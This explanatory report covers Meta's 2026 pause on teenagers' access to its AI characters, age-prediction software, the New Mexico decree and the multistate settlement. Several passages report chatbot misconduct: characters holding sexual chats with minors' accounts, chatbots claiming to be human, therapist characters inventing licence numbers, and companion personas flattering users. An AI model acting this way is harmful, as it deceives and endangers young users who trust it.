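# Meta's January 2026 pause on teenagers' access to its AI characters

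## Meta's AI characters and how teenagers came to use them

On 23 January 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, announced that in the coming weeks it would stop teenagers everywhere from using the AI characters in its apps. It said the suspension would last until a new version of the characters, with parental controls, was ready.

Meta posted the notice above an article from three months earlier, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had first promised those controls.

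An AI character is a chatbot inside one of Meta's apps that has a name, a personality and a backstory. Meta made the first ones itself and later let users make their own. Other companies offer similar products, the best known being Character.AI. The usual umbrella term is "companion chatbot", which covers any chatbot used or designed for ongoing personal, emotional or role-play conversation. Many of Meta's characters fit that description, though one that recommends camera lenses, for example, mostly doesn't.

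### How a character works

Every character runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text which words tend to follow which. The model has no fixed personality of its own. *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, a Meta paper from September 2023, describes how the company turns such a model into a chatbot fit for release. People labelled sample replies as safe or unsafe and rated replies for usefulness. Meta used those judgments to train two scoring programs, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and used the scores to adjust the model. It kept the two separate because they can conflict. For example, a full and accurate answer to a dangerous request is helpful but unsafe. Meta then added filters that check users' messages and the model's replies, and substitute a pre-written response when something looks harmful.

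The persona is a further layer, made mostly of written text. A developer can give a model standing instructions, which it receives along with whatever the user types. Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), a guide for people making their own characters, covers each part of a character, including a picture, a name and tagline, a description with instructions, a welcome message and example responses. A few characters could also speak aloud. Meta had licensed celebrity voices for this purpose, including that of the wrestler and actor John Cena, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*. The same model can play a sous-chef in one chat and a devoted friend in the next, depending on the text it starts from.

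The Meta AI assistant is the company's general-purpose chatbot. ConnectSafely's *Parent's guide to generative AI*, on Meta's site for families, explains that it helps with questions and travel plans, makes images on request and joins a group chat when someone types "@MetaAI". Unlike the characters, it has no backstory. But Meta released it together with the first characters, and in 2023 both were based on Meta's Llama 2 language model. The assistant stayed available to teenagers during the pause, although the technical difference between it and the characters is fairly small.

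### From celebrity alter egos to AI Studio

Meta introduced 28 characters in September 2023, in a US test release on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) lists fourteen that celebrities played at launch. Tom Brady, the American football quarterback, played Bru, a sports debater. Snoop Dogg played a Dungeon Master who ran adventure games, and the model Kendall Jenner played Billie, a "ride-or-die companion". Some of the characters suited a younger audience. The YouTuber MrBeast played a teasing big brother, and Meta described Dylan, a crafts expert, as a companion for Gen Z, whose younger half was still at school.

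The celebrity characters had profiles on Instagram and Facebook, as human users do. Platformer's *The synthetic social network is coming* pointed out that users would message them in the same inbox they used for friends and family.

That version lasted less than a year. At the end of July 2024, *Meta moves on from its celebrity lookalike AI chatbots* (Peters, 2024) reported that Meta had shut down the celebrity chatbots and was concentrating on AI Studio, a tool that lets users make their own characters. Meta had already used the name in 2023 for the platform on which it built its own characters. On 29 July 2024 the company began opening AI Studio to the US public, now with the newer Llama 3.1 model. According to Meta (2024), anyone could start from a template or from scratch and set the character's name, personality, tone, avatar and tagline. Users could keep their characters private, share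 them with friends and followers, or let anyone find and chat with them on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp or the web.

The examples Meta advertised were harmless enough: a chef's guide to local dining customs, a dog that gives positive affirmations, and Sammy The Stress Ball for bad days at work. Influencers could also set up an AI version of themselves to answer routine messages from fans, with a label on the replies. But the product had changed, because members of the public were now writing the instructions for as many characters as they liked, whereas Meta had commissioned the earlier 28 personas and could in principle read all of their instructions.

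### When under-18s got access

Teenagers could use the characters more or less from the start. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, heard of the plan before the launch and wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 27 September 2023. He urged the company to hold back any chatbot until it understood the effect on young users (Markey, 2023). Meta went ahead with the launch and replied on 25 October that it allowed only people aged 13 and up to use its generative AI features, and that it tested its models to keep them suitable for everyone from that age (Meta, 2023). Thirteen is also the minimum age for an Instagram or Facebook account, so teenagers old enough to have an account faced no further age limit.

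Markey had also asked whether Meta had researched the social and emotional impact of chatbots on younger users. In reply, Meta listed safeguards, such as a notice to supervising parents the first time their teenager chatted with an AI, but did not name any studies.

Briefly's *Meta allowed minors access to sex-talking chatbots despite staff concerns, lawsuit alleges*, an article about New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, dates the chatbots' release to early 2024. That date is hard to reconcile with the October 2023 letter unless it refers to a later batch of characters. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that internal documents from the same case indicate Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companion chatbots despite warnings from safety staff.

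Teenagers' access had narrowed well before the pause. In late April 2025, days after The Wall Street Journal reported that characters had held sexual conversations with accounts registered to children, 404 Media tried to open AI Studio from several accounts with under-18 birthdays and got an error page. Adult accounts could still open it. The test covered the page where people make and discover characters. Some characters evidently remained available to teenagers, because Mosseri and Wang wrote in October 2025 that teenagers could talk to "a limited group" of them, focused on topics like education, sports and hobbies. If that limit worked as described, the pause ended teenagers' access to a selection that Meta had already reduced.

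### Teen Accounts, supervision and the 13+ setting

A Teen Account is a restricted account that Meta applies automatically to users it believes are under 18. Meta relies on the birthday the user gave, or on its software's estimate if the software flags an adult birthday as possibly false. Mosseri and Wang say the design responds to concerns parents have raised with Meta about whom their children deal with, what they see and whether their time is well spent. Some of the restrictions on what teenagers see came earlier, when Meta's *New Protections to Give Teens More Age-Appropriate Experiences on Our Apps* (2024) announced limits on sensitive content on Instagram and Facebook. Meta's AI protections for teenagers depend on the same judgment about age, so a fifteen-year-old whom Meta takes for an adult gets the adult chatbots.

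Supervision links a parent's account to a teenager's, and families have to opt in. A supervising parent can limit daily use of an app, including time with chatbots, to as little as 15 minutes, and can see whether the teenager talks to AI characters. Meta later added topic insights, which list the subjects the teenager has raised with the Meta AI assistant. The list covers the last seven days and shows at most ten topics at a time, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. Parents can't see the messages or replies, and the teenager can see the same list. The categories are broad. "Health and Wellbeing", for example, is divided into fitness, physical health and mental health, according to Brandcom's *Meta Launches AI Tools For Supervision Of Teens*. When Meta announced its plans for these controls, Fortune (2025) reported that parents would not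 be able to turn the assistant off. Teenagers without a supervising parent have only the Teen Account defaults.

The 13+ content setting is Meta's default limit on what teenagers see and on what its AI tells them. Meta introduced it in October 2025 and at first advertised it as PG-13, after the American film rating that warns parents of children under 13. Meta's stated goal is for its chatbots to give no answer that would feel out of place in a film suitable for age 13. In April 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, the body behind the ratings, Meta stated in a note added to its October post that the association had not worked on the setting, does not rate anything on Instagram and does not endorse Meta's approach. The analogy was especially loose for chatbots, because raters watch a finished film but a chatbot produces new lines in every conversation, so Meta can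 only train and filter towards the standard.

### Why a persona raises different worries

Meta intended its AI characters for conversation rather than quick factual questions. Its launch post said that chatting with them "should feel like talking to familiar people", which was why Meta hired celebrities.

Memory adds to the effect, because Meta's AIs can carry details from one conversation into a later one. In the company's example, a user who mentions loving beach vacations may later get suggestions for places with beautiful beaches. A character that plays the confidant can similarly bring up what a fourteen-year-old typed last week about a break-up or a parent, and the exchange begins to resemble friendship. At launch, users could delete a chatbot's copy of their messages by typing a reset command.

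A persona instructed to be a loyal companion will also tend to flatter users and take their side. Tuning a model on human ratings may strengthen this tendency, since people often rate agreement highly. A real friend sometimes gets bored or objects, which may be what a teenager needs when they are wrong about something or in trouble.

A character can also pass itself off as human. Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, tested Meta's chatbots and found that they regularly misled teenagers by claiming to be real. 404 Media found therapist characters that made up licence numbers. Markey had argued in 2023 that young people may spend longer on the apps if they feel that they are chatting with a real person, which could increase Meta's revenue from advertising, its main source of income.

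These worries extend to the assistant, which can also retain details and which a lonely teenager could confide in. Common Sense Media recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI. Mosseri and Wang maintain that Meta does not aim to replace human interaction, and they list learning to code, graphic design and help with difficult school subjects as benefits for teenagers. Those benefits are good arguments for offering teenagers an assistant, but much weaker ones for offering them a character like Billie.

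### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

- September 2023: Meta launches the Meta AI assistant and 28 AI characters in the United States.
- 27 September 2023: Senator Markey asks Meta to hold back its chatbots.
- 25 October 2023: Meta tells Markey that its AI features are open to users from the age of 13.
- 9 January 2024: Meta announces limits on sensitive content for teenagers on Instagram and Facebook.
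- 29 July 2024: Meta opens AI Studio to the US public.
- 30 July 2024: The Verge reports the end of the celebrity chatbots.
- Late April 2025: Instagram blocks AI Studio for accounts with under-18 birthdays.
- 14 August 2025: Reuters reports on Meta's internal rules for chatbot conversations with children.
- 28 August 2025: Common Sense Media advises against any use of Meta AI by under-18s.
- 8 September 2025: Markey (2025) asks Meta to end minors' access to its chatbots.
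- 17 October 2025: Meta announces parental controls for AI characters.
- 23 January 2026: Meta announces the pause.
- 26 January 2026: Internal Meta documents from the New Mexico lawsuit become public.
- 16 April 2026: Meta adds its note on the Motion Picture Association.
- 16 July 2026: Meta promises alerts to parents when AI chats suggest a suicide risk, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026).
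- 6 August 2026: The New Mexico decree finds Meta a public nuisance and orders changes to its apps.
- 10 August 2026: Meta ends the creation and editing of characters in AI Studio; existing ones stay active.
- 26 August 2026: Meta announces the multistate settlement, with 51 attorneys general, in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).
- 9 September 2026: Meta launches a free personal agent, as reported by Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Muse personal AI*.
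- 5 October 2026: Supervision reaches the separate Meta AI app, as reported by Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*.

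## What the pause switched off and what it left running

Meta posted its four-paragraph notice at 9 a.m. Pacific time on 23 January 2026 and left the October article in place underneath. The same page therefore announced that teenagers would lose the AI characters and that parents would get a switch for turning them off, which was easy to misread. Engadget corrected *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) later that morning to clarify that the parental controls had not come out yet.

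### The wording of the notice

Under Meta's wording, the pause covers anyone who has given the company a teenage birthday, whatever type of account they have, though Engadget wrote of users "with teen accounts". It also covers "people who claim to be adults but who we suspect are teens". Meta bases this suspicion on age prediction software, which estimates from an account's behaviour and connections whether its owner is a minor.

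Meta described the pause as global. It could apply everywhere to users whose stated birthdays made them teenagers, but to suspected teenagers only where Meta ran the software that identifies them. Meta's *Timeline of tools, features, and resources to help support teens and parents* records tests of that software in the United States from April 2025 and in the UK, Australia and Canada from September 2025. The timeline ends in October 2025. Unless Meta had extended the software to Italy by the time of the cut-off, a fifteen-year-old there with a false adult birthday would have kept access to the characters. In Australia, certain social media platforms have been barred from letting under-16s hold accounts since 10 December 2025, according to *Meta AI*, a guide from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. On any Meta app that the ban covers, the pause could affect only 16- and 17-year-olds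 with valid accounts.

Meta was vaguer about the timing. Teenagers would lose access "starting in the coming weeks", and the pause would last until "the updated experience is ready". Meta gave no date for that and had not yet shown the new product to anyone outside the company. Sophie Vogel, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that the company was rebuilding the characters for adults as well as teenagers and did not want to build the parental controls twice (*Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*, reposted by Ammon News).

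Meta had used similar language in August 2025, when another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, said the company was limiting teenagers to "a select group of AI characters for now", a remark quoted in *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*. Five months later Meta replaced that temporary limit with a stricter one that was also temporary.

### Which apps

The notice refers only to "our apps", and news outlets named different ones. Storyboard18 mentioned Instagram and Facebook. YPulse's *Meta is suspending teen’s access to AI characters* (2026) added Messenger, and Digital Pakistan listed WhatsApp too. Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul* referred to "all social media platforms", while Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, a Bloomberg item relaying a TechCrunch report, wrote "all its apps".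 Associated Press' *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) listed no affected apps and only identified Meta as the owner of Instagram and WhatsApp. Each outlet seems to have interpreted the same phrase for itself, so the longer lists are weak evidence that the pause reached WhatsApp.

Messenger is the easier case. Neowin's *WhatsApp beta users can now craft their own AI chatbots* confirms that Messenger had AI characters. Messenger also has Teen Accounts and parental supervision. Meta's help page on topic insights, written for parents who supervise teenagers on Instagram and Messenger, states that teenagers can chat only with the Meta AI assistant.

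The situation on WhatsApp is less clear, partly because reports differ on who had characters there. When Meta launched the characters in 2023, WhatsApp announced that some users could begin testing chats with dozens of them. The Verge Today's *Whatsapp beta ai chatbot tab*, a copy of a January 2025 article, describes a test version with a tab for "Popular AI characters" and adds that WhatsApp's chatbots were available only in the United States and certain other countries. But Neowin reported that people could not yet chat with such personas in the regular version of WhatsApp. The two reports may describe different countries or versions of the app.

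It is also unclear how Meta would know a WhatsApp user's age. Its timeline lists the launch of Teen Accounts on Instagram in 2024 and on Facebook and Messenger from April 2025, but has no entry for WhatsApp. The phrase "across our apps" would naturally include WhatsApp, and Meta made no exception for it, but neither the notice nor the help page explains how the pause works there.

### The day before, and the October plan

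On 22 January teenagers still had the limited group of characters that Mosseri and Wang had described in October. The two executives did not name the characters or say how many there were, so it is hard to measure what teenagers lost. If teenagers could also reach characters outside that group, the pause removed more than study helpers and sports fans. A complete ban is also easier to enforce than a selection that Meta staff have to keep free of unsuitable characters.

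The pause went much further than the October plan. Mosseri and Wang had promised to let parents turn off one-on-one chats with all characters or block particular ones. Both options work through supervision, so a teenager whose parents never set it up would have kept the characters. The pause switched the characters off for every teenager, whether or not their parents used supervision, and parents who were happy with a homework character had no way to allow it.

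The pause also applied in more countries than the parental controls would have at first. Meta had planned to introduce the controls on Instagram first, in English, in the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls would cover characters on Facebook, Instagram and the Meta AI app. A teenager in Brazil or Poland could have waited a long time for them, whereas the pause applied there as soon as it took effect.

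It is unknown how many families would have used the parental switch. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, published in April 2026, reported that the number of American teenagers enrolled in supervision had more than doubled since the previous year, but did not give the total. Switching the characters off for all teenagers was the stronger child-safety measure because it did not depend on parents finding the setting.

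### What the assistant could still do

The Meta AI assistant stayed available to teenagers for "helpful information and educational opportunities", with default protections. The October plan also left it on. The assistant is harder to avoid than any character because, according to eSafety, Meta builds it into the search bars, feeds and messaging features of Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Users can mute its chats but can't remove it.

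Meta's AI assistant was still open to teenagers in the autumn. Hutchinson reported on 5 October 2026 that parents could switch a teenager's setting in the separate Meta AI app from the default 13+ to the stricter Limited Content. Bell (2026) wrote on 29 October, in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*, that Meta would also notify parents about conversations with the assistant.

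According to Meta's help page, the assistant should refuse to discuss suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or to hold romantic or sexual conversations with them, and it should point them to sources of help where appropriate. Stricter guidelines apply to profanity and risky stunts. These rules all concern subject matter, and the page has no rule against role-play, so a teenager who asks the assistant to explain fractions as a grumpy pirate does not seem to be breaking any of them. Users can give the assistant much the same instructions in chat that a character's creator would write.

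The topics Meta shows parents suggest what it expects teenagers to ask for. They include fictional worlds, creative writing, "romantic writing", friendships, self-identity and "interactions with AI". One of Meta's sample questions comes from a teenager who wants to help a friend whose siblings ignore him. This doesn't prove that the assistant goes along with these requests, because Meta shows parents a topic even when the assistant declined to answer. A single question also brings up every sub-topic in its category, so a parent may see "romantic writing" when their child asked for help with a lab report.

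Meta does not say in the notice or on the help page whether the assistant would keep up a persona with teenagers over days or weeks, or speak to them in a celebrity's voice. In 2025 Meta sharply reduced what the licensed celebrity voices would do in explicit audio conversations, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by 404 Media. That limit applied to sexual content for all users and left open whether teenagers could use the voices for anything else.

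The difference between the characters and the assistant is partly in how they are presented. A character appears in the inbox complete, whereas a teenager using the assistant has to invent a persona and ask for it. The extra effort probably deters many, and Meta no longer suggests a ready-made friend to a thirteen-year-old, but a teenager who badly wants a companion can still try to make one with the assistant.

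Critics doubted that the distinction protected anyone. Before the pause, a Common Sense Media risk assessment had found that Meta's safety systems failed vulnerable teenagers both in direct chats with Meta AI and in versions that act like companions, and that Meta AI remembered details of dangerous conversations and brought them up again. Those tests date from the summer of 2025, around the time Meta announced it was retraining its chatbots, so they don't establish how the assistant behaved in 2026. Josh Golin, who heads the children's advocacy group Fairplay, still argued more broadly in its *Statement on Meta Allowing Parents to See Topics Their Teens Ask Meta* (April 2026) that the chatbots' main function is to keep young people on the platform by encouraging unhealthy emotional connections. The characters were supposedly gone for teenagers by then, so his criticism applies mainly to the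 assistant. The assistant's refusal to engage in romantic talk weakens that criticism somewhat, but teenagers can still get into the habit of using a chatbot that avoids romance.

### Old chats, creators, businesses and glasses

Meta has not explained in either the notice or the help page what happened to characters that teenagers made before Instagram closed AI Studio to them in April 2025. Existing characters stayed active even after Meta stopped everyone from making new ones in August 2026, so adults may still be chatting with a character that a sixteen-year-old published in 2024.

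The help page also leaves the status of old conversations unclear. It says under-18s can't chat with characters at all, then says Meta has removed "new chats with AIs" for them, which might suggest that earlier chats survive in some form. The most likely reading is that teenagers can't continue old conversations, but it is unknown whether they can still reread or download them.

The AI versions of themselves that influencers set up are probably off too, because they are AI Studio products and the help page puts its ban under the heading "AI Studio Characters". Business chatbots are a separate product line, which Meta's *Business AIs helping you handle WhatsApp chats at scale* presents as an extension of a company's staff, trained on what the business has already posted on Meta's apps. Read literally, the rule that teenagers can chat only with Meta AI would stop a fifteen-year-old from asking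 a shoe shop's bot about sizes. Meta may not have meant that, and the notice does not mention business bots.

ConnectSafely noted in 2025 that Meta's AI assistant was available to everyone and could talk to users through the company's Ray-Ban glasses. Meta announced no change for the glasses in January 2026.

| Feature, for teenagers | Before the pause | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Chats with AI characters | A limited group, on subjects like education, sports and hobbies | Off, according to Meta's help page |
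| Making and finding characters in AI Studio | Closed on Instagram since April 2025 | Off |
| Old chats with characters | Open for the permitted characters | No new messages, it seems; rereading unclear |
| Influencers' AI versions | Unclear | Probably off |
| Business chatbots | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta AI assistant in Facebook, Instagram and Messenger | On | On |
| Separate Meta AI app | On | On, with parental supervision from October 2026 |
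| Assistant in smart glasses | On | No announced change |
| Parents' off switch for characters | Promised for early 2026 | Postponed to the new characters |

### Evidence that access ended

The best evidence that the cut-off took effect is Meta's help page, where the company writes that "Teens can only chat with Meta AI and not AI characters." The cut-off had happened by the time Meta published this version, which can't be older than April 2026 because it describes topic insights, a feature launched that month. The page does not give the day of the cut-off, and the rollout may have varied by country or app.

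Other likely sources give no date. The further note that Meta added to the October article on 16 April 2026 concerns film ratings. The April post about topic insights does not mention the characters, although Mosseri and Wang had promised parents insights into chats with the characters. The American Bazaar (2026) wrote in April that Meta had "paused teen access" in January, which repeats the announcement and wrongly suggests that teenagers lost access immediately.

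Nobody outside Meta appears to have published a test of the cut-off, though one would not be difficult. A tester could use the method 404 Media used on AI Studio to check the characters in each app, ideally with an older account that still had a conversation in its inbox. Checking the rule for suspected teenagers would take more work, because the tester would first have to get Meta's software to flag an account with an adult birthday.

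## How Meta decides that an account belongs to a teenager

Meta can turn off its AI characters for a fifteen-year-old who gave their real birthday at sign-up. According to the notice above Mosseri and Wang's article, the pause also covers a fifteen-year-old who claimed to be twenty, but only if Meta's age prediction software identifies the account as a teenager's.

People can easily give a false birthday. Meta traditionally took their word for their age and did not ask for a photo ID, according to the Reuters reporters Knauth and Jones. When New Mexico sued over harm to children, Meta spent considerable time at trial on how often adolescents tried to get around its age checks, according to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

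"Age assurance" is the industry's term for all the ways of establishing someone's age. It covers stated birthdays, age prediction, facial age estimates and identity documents. Meta uses all four at different points.

### From the birthday to the appeal

Meta starts from the birthday a user gives and checks it mainly when the user later tries to change it. According to Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026), anyone who tries to change their birthday from under 18 to over 18 must show an identity document or let Yoti, an outside company, estimate their age from their face. This check does not catch teenagers who gave a false adult birthday from the start.

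For those accounts, Meta looks at behaviour. It has named some of the signals it uses, but not all of them or how much each one counts. Value the Markets' *Instagram tries using AI to determine if teens are pretending*, a news story from the start of the tests, mentions the type of content an account interacts with, its profile information and the date it was created. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement bets on AI*, adds the posts people like, comment on or linger over, who their friends are and when they log in, since someone who is always offline during school hours is probably at school.

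Being offline during school hours or posting about birthday parties proves little on its own, because teachers and parents do these things too. The software has to combine many weak signals, and an account with years of history provides more of them than a new one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI says it tracks more than 2,000 signals to detect users under 18. Meta has given no comparable number.

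In May 2026 Meta announced that its AI would scan photos and videos for visual clues to age, as part of its search for children under 13. Ortutay quotes a version of the announcement that gave "height or bone structure" as examples. On 31 July Meta issued a correction to clarify that the AI does not use biometric data or identify who is in a picture, and the post now mentions only "visual cues". The scanning runs in select countries, and Meta does not say whether it also uses the scans to tell sixteen-year-olds from adults.

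Meta has not published how it turns the signals into a decision. Programs of this type, called classifiers, generally learn from accounts whose owners' ages the company knows or believes it knows. They then give every other account a score for how likely it is to belong to a minor. The company picks a threshold and acts on the accounts that score above it. The threshold is partly a policy choice, since Meta could set the same software to act on weak evidence or only on strong evidence.

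Once the software flags an account, Meta moves it into Teen Account settings, and the owner should lose the AI characters as well.

An adult can contest the result. When the tests began in April 2025, Meta said that adults whom the software mistook for teenagers would be able to change their settings, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Testing AI That Can Catch Teenagers*. By May 2026, if Meta suspected that people had misstated their age to avoid its protections, it was asking them for an ID or an age estimate from Yoti, which is based on a video selfie. Meta promises to delete identity documents within 30 days, Ortutay reports.

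Parents can also help correct a teenager's stated age. Instagram's *Working with Parents and New Technology to Enroll More Teens* (2025) describes notifications that give parents tips for checking this age with their teenager. Meta extended these notifications to American parents on Facebook in May 2026. They work only if the parent knows that the account exists.

### Where the software was running

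Meta introduced age prediction for suspected teenagers gradually, and much of the expansion came after it had announced the pause.

| Date | App | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Instagram | United States, as a test |
| September 2025 | Instagram | UK, Australia and Canada, as tests |
| From May 2026 | Instagram | 27 EU countries and Brazil |
| From May 2026 | Facebook | United States |
| June 2026, as planned | Facebook | UK and EU |
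| During 2026, as an aim | Instagram | Worldwide |

When Meta announced a global pause in January 2026, its software for detecting teenagers who had given false adult birthdays worked on one app in four countries. Meta said the software first launched on Facebook in May, in the United States. Unless Meta used another program for the pause, teenagers in the EU with false adult birthdays would have kept access to all the characters available to adults on Instagram until at least May and on Facebook until at least June. The May announcement gives no date for Messenger and does not mention WhatsApp.

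### What the errors add up to

A worked example shows why the threshold is so important. All its percentages are invented, because Meta has published none.

Suppose 1,000,000 accounts state an adult age. That is close to New Mexico's 1,030,640 monthly adult Instagram users in March 2024, according to internal Meta data presented to the state's First Judicial District Court. Suppose also that 5% of the accounts, or 50,000, belong to teenagers, and that the software catches 90% of those teenagers and wrongly flags 3% of the adults.

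Suppose a classifier checks 1 million accounts, of which 50,000 belong to teenagers and 950,000 to adults. If it flags 45,000 of the teenagers and 3% of the adults, which is 28,500 people, then 39% of the 73,500 people it flags are adults. That share is much higher than the 3% error rate because there are nineteen adults for every teenager.

If Meta sets a higher score threshold for acting on an account, it mistakes fewer adults for teenagers but misses more teenagers. A lower threshold has the opposite effect. The catch rates and error rates in this table are also invented.

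| Threshold | Teenagers found | Teenagers missed | Adults wrongly restricted | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: catches 70% of teenagers, flags 0.5% of adults | 35,000 | 15,000 | 4,750 | 88% |
| Middle: catches 90%, flags 3% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 28,500 | 61% |
| Low: catches 97%, flags 8% | 48,500 | 1,500 | 76,000 | 39% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds another 10,000 teenagers and restricts about 2.4 more adults for each one. Lowering it from middle to low finds only 3,500 more teenagers and restricts almost 14 more adults for each. The ratio rises because the teenagers found last have the accounts that look most like those of adults.

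Meta uses the same kind of flag to decide who gets a Teen Account, which limits contacts and content, so an adult flagged by mistake loses much more than access to AI characters. If the flag affected only the characters, the low threshold might still be reasonable, because a thirteen-year-old whom the software misses may get a chatbot meant for adults, while an adult flagged by mistake would only be annoyed at losing the chatbot until they could prove their age.

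The accuracy of the flags also depends on what share of accounts belong to teenagers. If only 1% did, the middle threshold would find 9,000 teenagers and restrict 29,700 adults, so 23% of the flags would be right. The New Mexico judge found Facebook far less popular with adolescents than Instagram, so the same software may be right less often when it flags an account on Facebook.

### What has been measured

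Meta reported in May 2026 that it had placed "millions of accounts" in teen protections on Instagram in the first four countries. That total can't show how accurate the software is, because it counts right and wrong flags together and leaves out the teenagers the software missed. In the invented example, Meta could truthfully report moving 73,500 accounts, even though 28,500 of them belonged to adults.

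eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* made the same complaint about the May launch, noting that the company had released no performance data. Meta did write that AI was more accurate than its human reviewers at handling reports of underage accounts, but it gave no figures for that either. The age-assurance part of the New Mexico decree contains no error rate for Meta's software, although it followed about ten weeks of trial.

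A useful test would use accounts whose owners' ages have been verified, and would count both teenagers classified as adults and adults classified as teenagers. Meta has some verified ages from people who showed an ID, but they are a poor sample because many were required to show one when they tried to change their birthday or were already suspected of misstating their age.

There is more independent evidence on estimating age from a face, which matters for appeals rather than for the original flag. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested such software and found in 2024 that it had improved, but that no algorithm clearly beat the others. According to eWeek, accuracy varied with image quality, age, sex and country of birth. An adult's chance of a successful appeal may therefore depend partly on their phone camera and where they were born.

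Companies tend to quote an average error in years. Ortutay reports that Matt Kaufman, chief safety officer of the gaming site Roblox, has said the site's face checks are accurate to within one or two years for people between about 5 and 25. Even if that is right, it doesn't help Meta much with users close to 18. A two-year error can make a seventeen-year-old appear to be nineteen, and so able to use the characters, or make a nineteen-year-old appear to be a minor. The same error doesn't matter for a thirteen-year-old, who would still be classed as a minor.

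Biometric Update, a trade publication, wrote that Australia had proof Meta was bad at keeping children off its platforms. Keeping children off an app is a different task from sorting its teenage users from its adult ones. Both depend on detecting false birthdays, but a failure at the first doesn't show how often Meta gets the second wrong.

### Why the New Mexico judge ordered so little

On 6 August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court called age verification "the key to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents". He adopted Meta's proposals for it, which he described as "far from ideal or sufficient".

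Biedscheid's main obstacle was the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). This federal law forbids online services from knowingly collecting personal information from a child under 13 unless they meet certain conditions, such as telling the parents and getting their consent. Under the rule that implements the law, collection includes both asking a child to submit personal data and passively tracking a child online. Biedscheid concluded that he could not order Meta to do either, even to find out how old someone was.

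The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, had tried to ease this problem in February 2026 by announcing that it would not act against companies that collect personal information solely to determine age. Biedscheid did not think he could rely on this, because the agency had not changed the rule itself and could reverse the policy. Knauth and Jones report that the policy also does not stop states from enforcing COPPA themselves. They note that advocates for children regard the law as a distraction that social media companies use to avoid responsibility.

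COPPA explains the judge's caution about age 13 better than his caution about age 18, the cutoff that matters for AI characters. He accepted that people near 18 usually have a driving licence, a passport or a consumer history that Meta could easily use to determine their age. Twelve- and thirteen-year-olds rarely have any of these. COPPA also deprives Meta of data it would need to train a better classifier for the youngest users.

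The judge's other reasons apply to users of any age. He had authority over Meta but not over other social media companies, app stores or phone companies, and heavy age checks on Meta alone would probably send users to its competitors. He also rejected the state's more drastic proposals for the youngest users, such as having them appear before a judge to establish their age.

What he did order comes in nine parts. The ones that bear on teenagers require Meta to:

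- keep improving its age models in New Mexico, including with additional signals
- examine profiles, images, posts and comments for admissions of a different age
- treat anyone it believes to be under 18 as a minor until they prove otherwise, even if it can't estimate their exact age
- run an appeal process that deals promptly with mistaken estimates.

Most of the rest concerns children under 13. Meta must ask suspected children for proof of age, delete their accounts if they don't provide it within 30 days, and look for other children among the friends of those it removes. It must also try to develop a dedicated model for predicting which users are under 13 within two years, and work with schools or a child safety organisation on a portal for reporting suspect accounts.

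The decree sets no accuracy target, so Meta could comply by improving its software slightly from an unknown level of accuracy. It requires a written progress report every six months, the first by 31 December 2026 unless an appeal delays it. WhatsApp is exempt.

### The promise to the other states

Twenty days later, in the multistate settlement, Meta accepted numerical limits on its errors. Within a year it must apply at least one age assurance method to every Facebook and Instagram user in the participating states. It can use its own methods or buy them from outside companies. A method fails when it passes a minor off as an adult too often, and the settlement sets these ceilings:

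| Method | Deadline | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from an outside company | One year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own | One year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own | Two years | 5% | 10% |

The limits are looser for older teenagers, who are harder to tell from adults. If the 50,000 hidden teenagers in the invented example were split evenly between the two age groups, Meta's own software could miss up to 5,250 of them after one year and 3,750 after two. With the middle threshold, the software would narrowly meet the one-year limit but not the two-year limit.

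None of these deadlines has arrived. The payment schedule described by PPC Land implies that the settlement took effect on 27 August 2026, so the first limits apply from late August 2027. The limits exclude "method circumvention", so a teenager who gets around an age check does not count as an error. The share of teenagers with adult access could therefore be higher than the official error rate.

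The settlement also requires Meta to limit repeated attempts at an age check and to watch for behaviour suggesting that someone has cheated. Meta can then ask a suspected teenager for another check, and anyone who refuses gets a teenager's account.

Once a new account is fourteen days old, Meta must treat its owner as a teenager if it has not assessed their age, although the agreement makes some separate provision for people who state an adult age. It is less clear what happens to existing users who decline an age check. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, expects that they will probably get teen settings too, unless Meta can establish from information it already holds that they are adults (EFF, 2026). It suggests that a Facebook account more than 18 years old might serve as evidence.

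Knauth and Jones note that Meta does not have to check everyone's photo ID or ask everyone for a video selfie. Many adults may never notice that Meta has assessed them.

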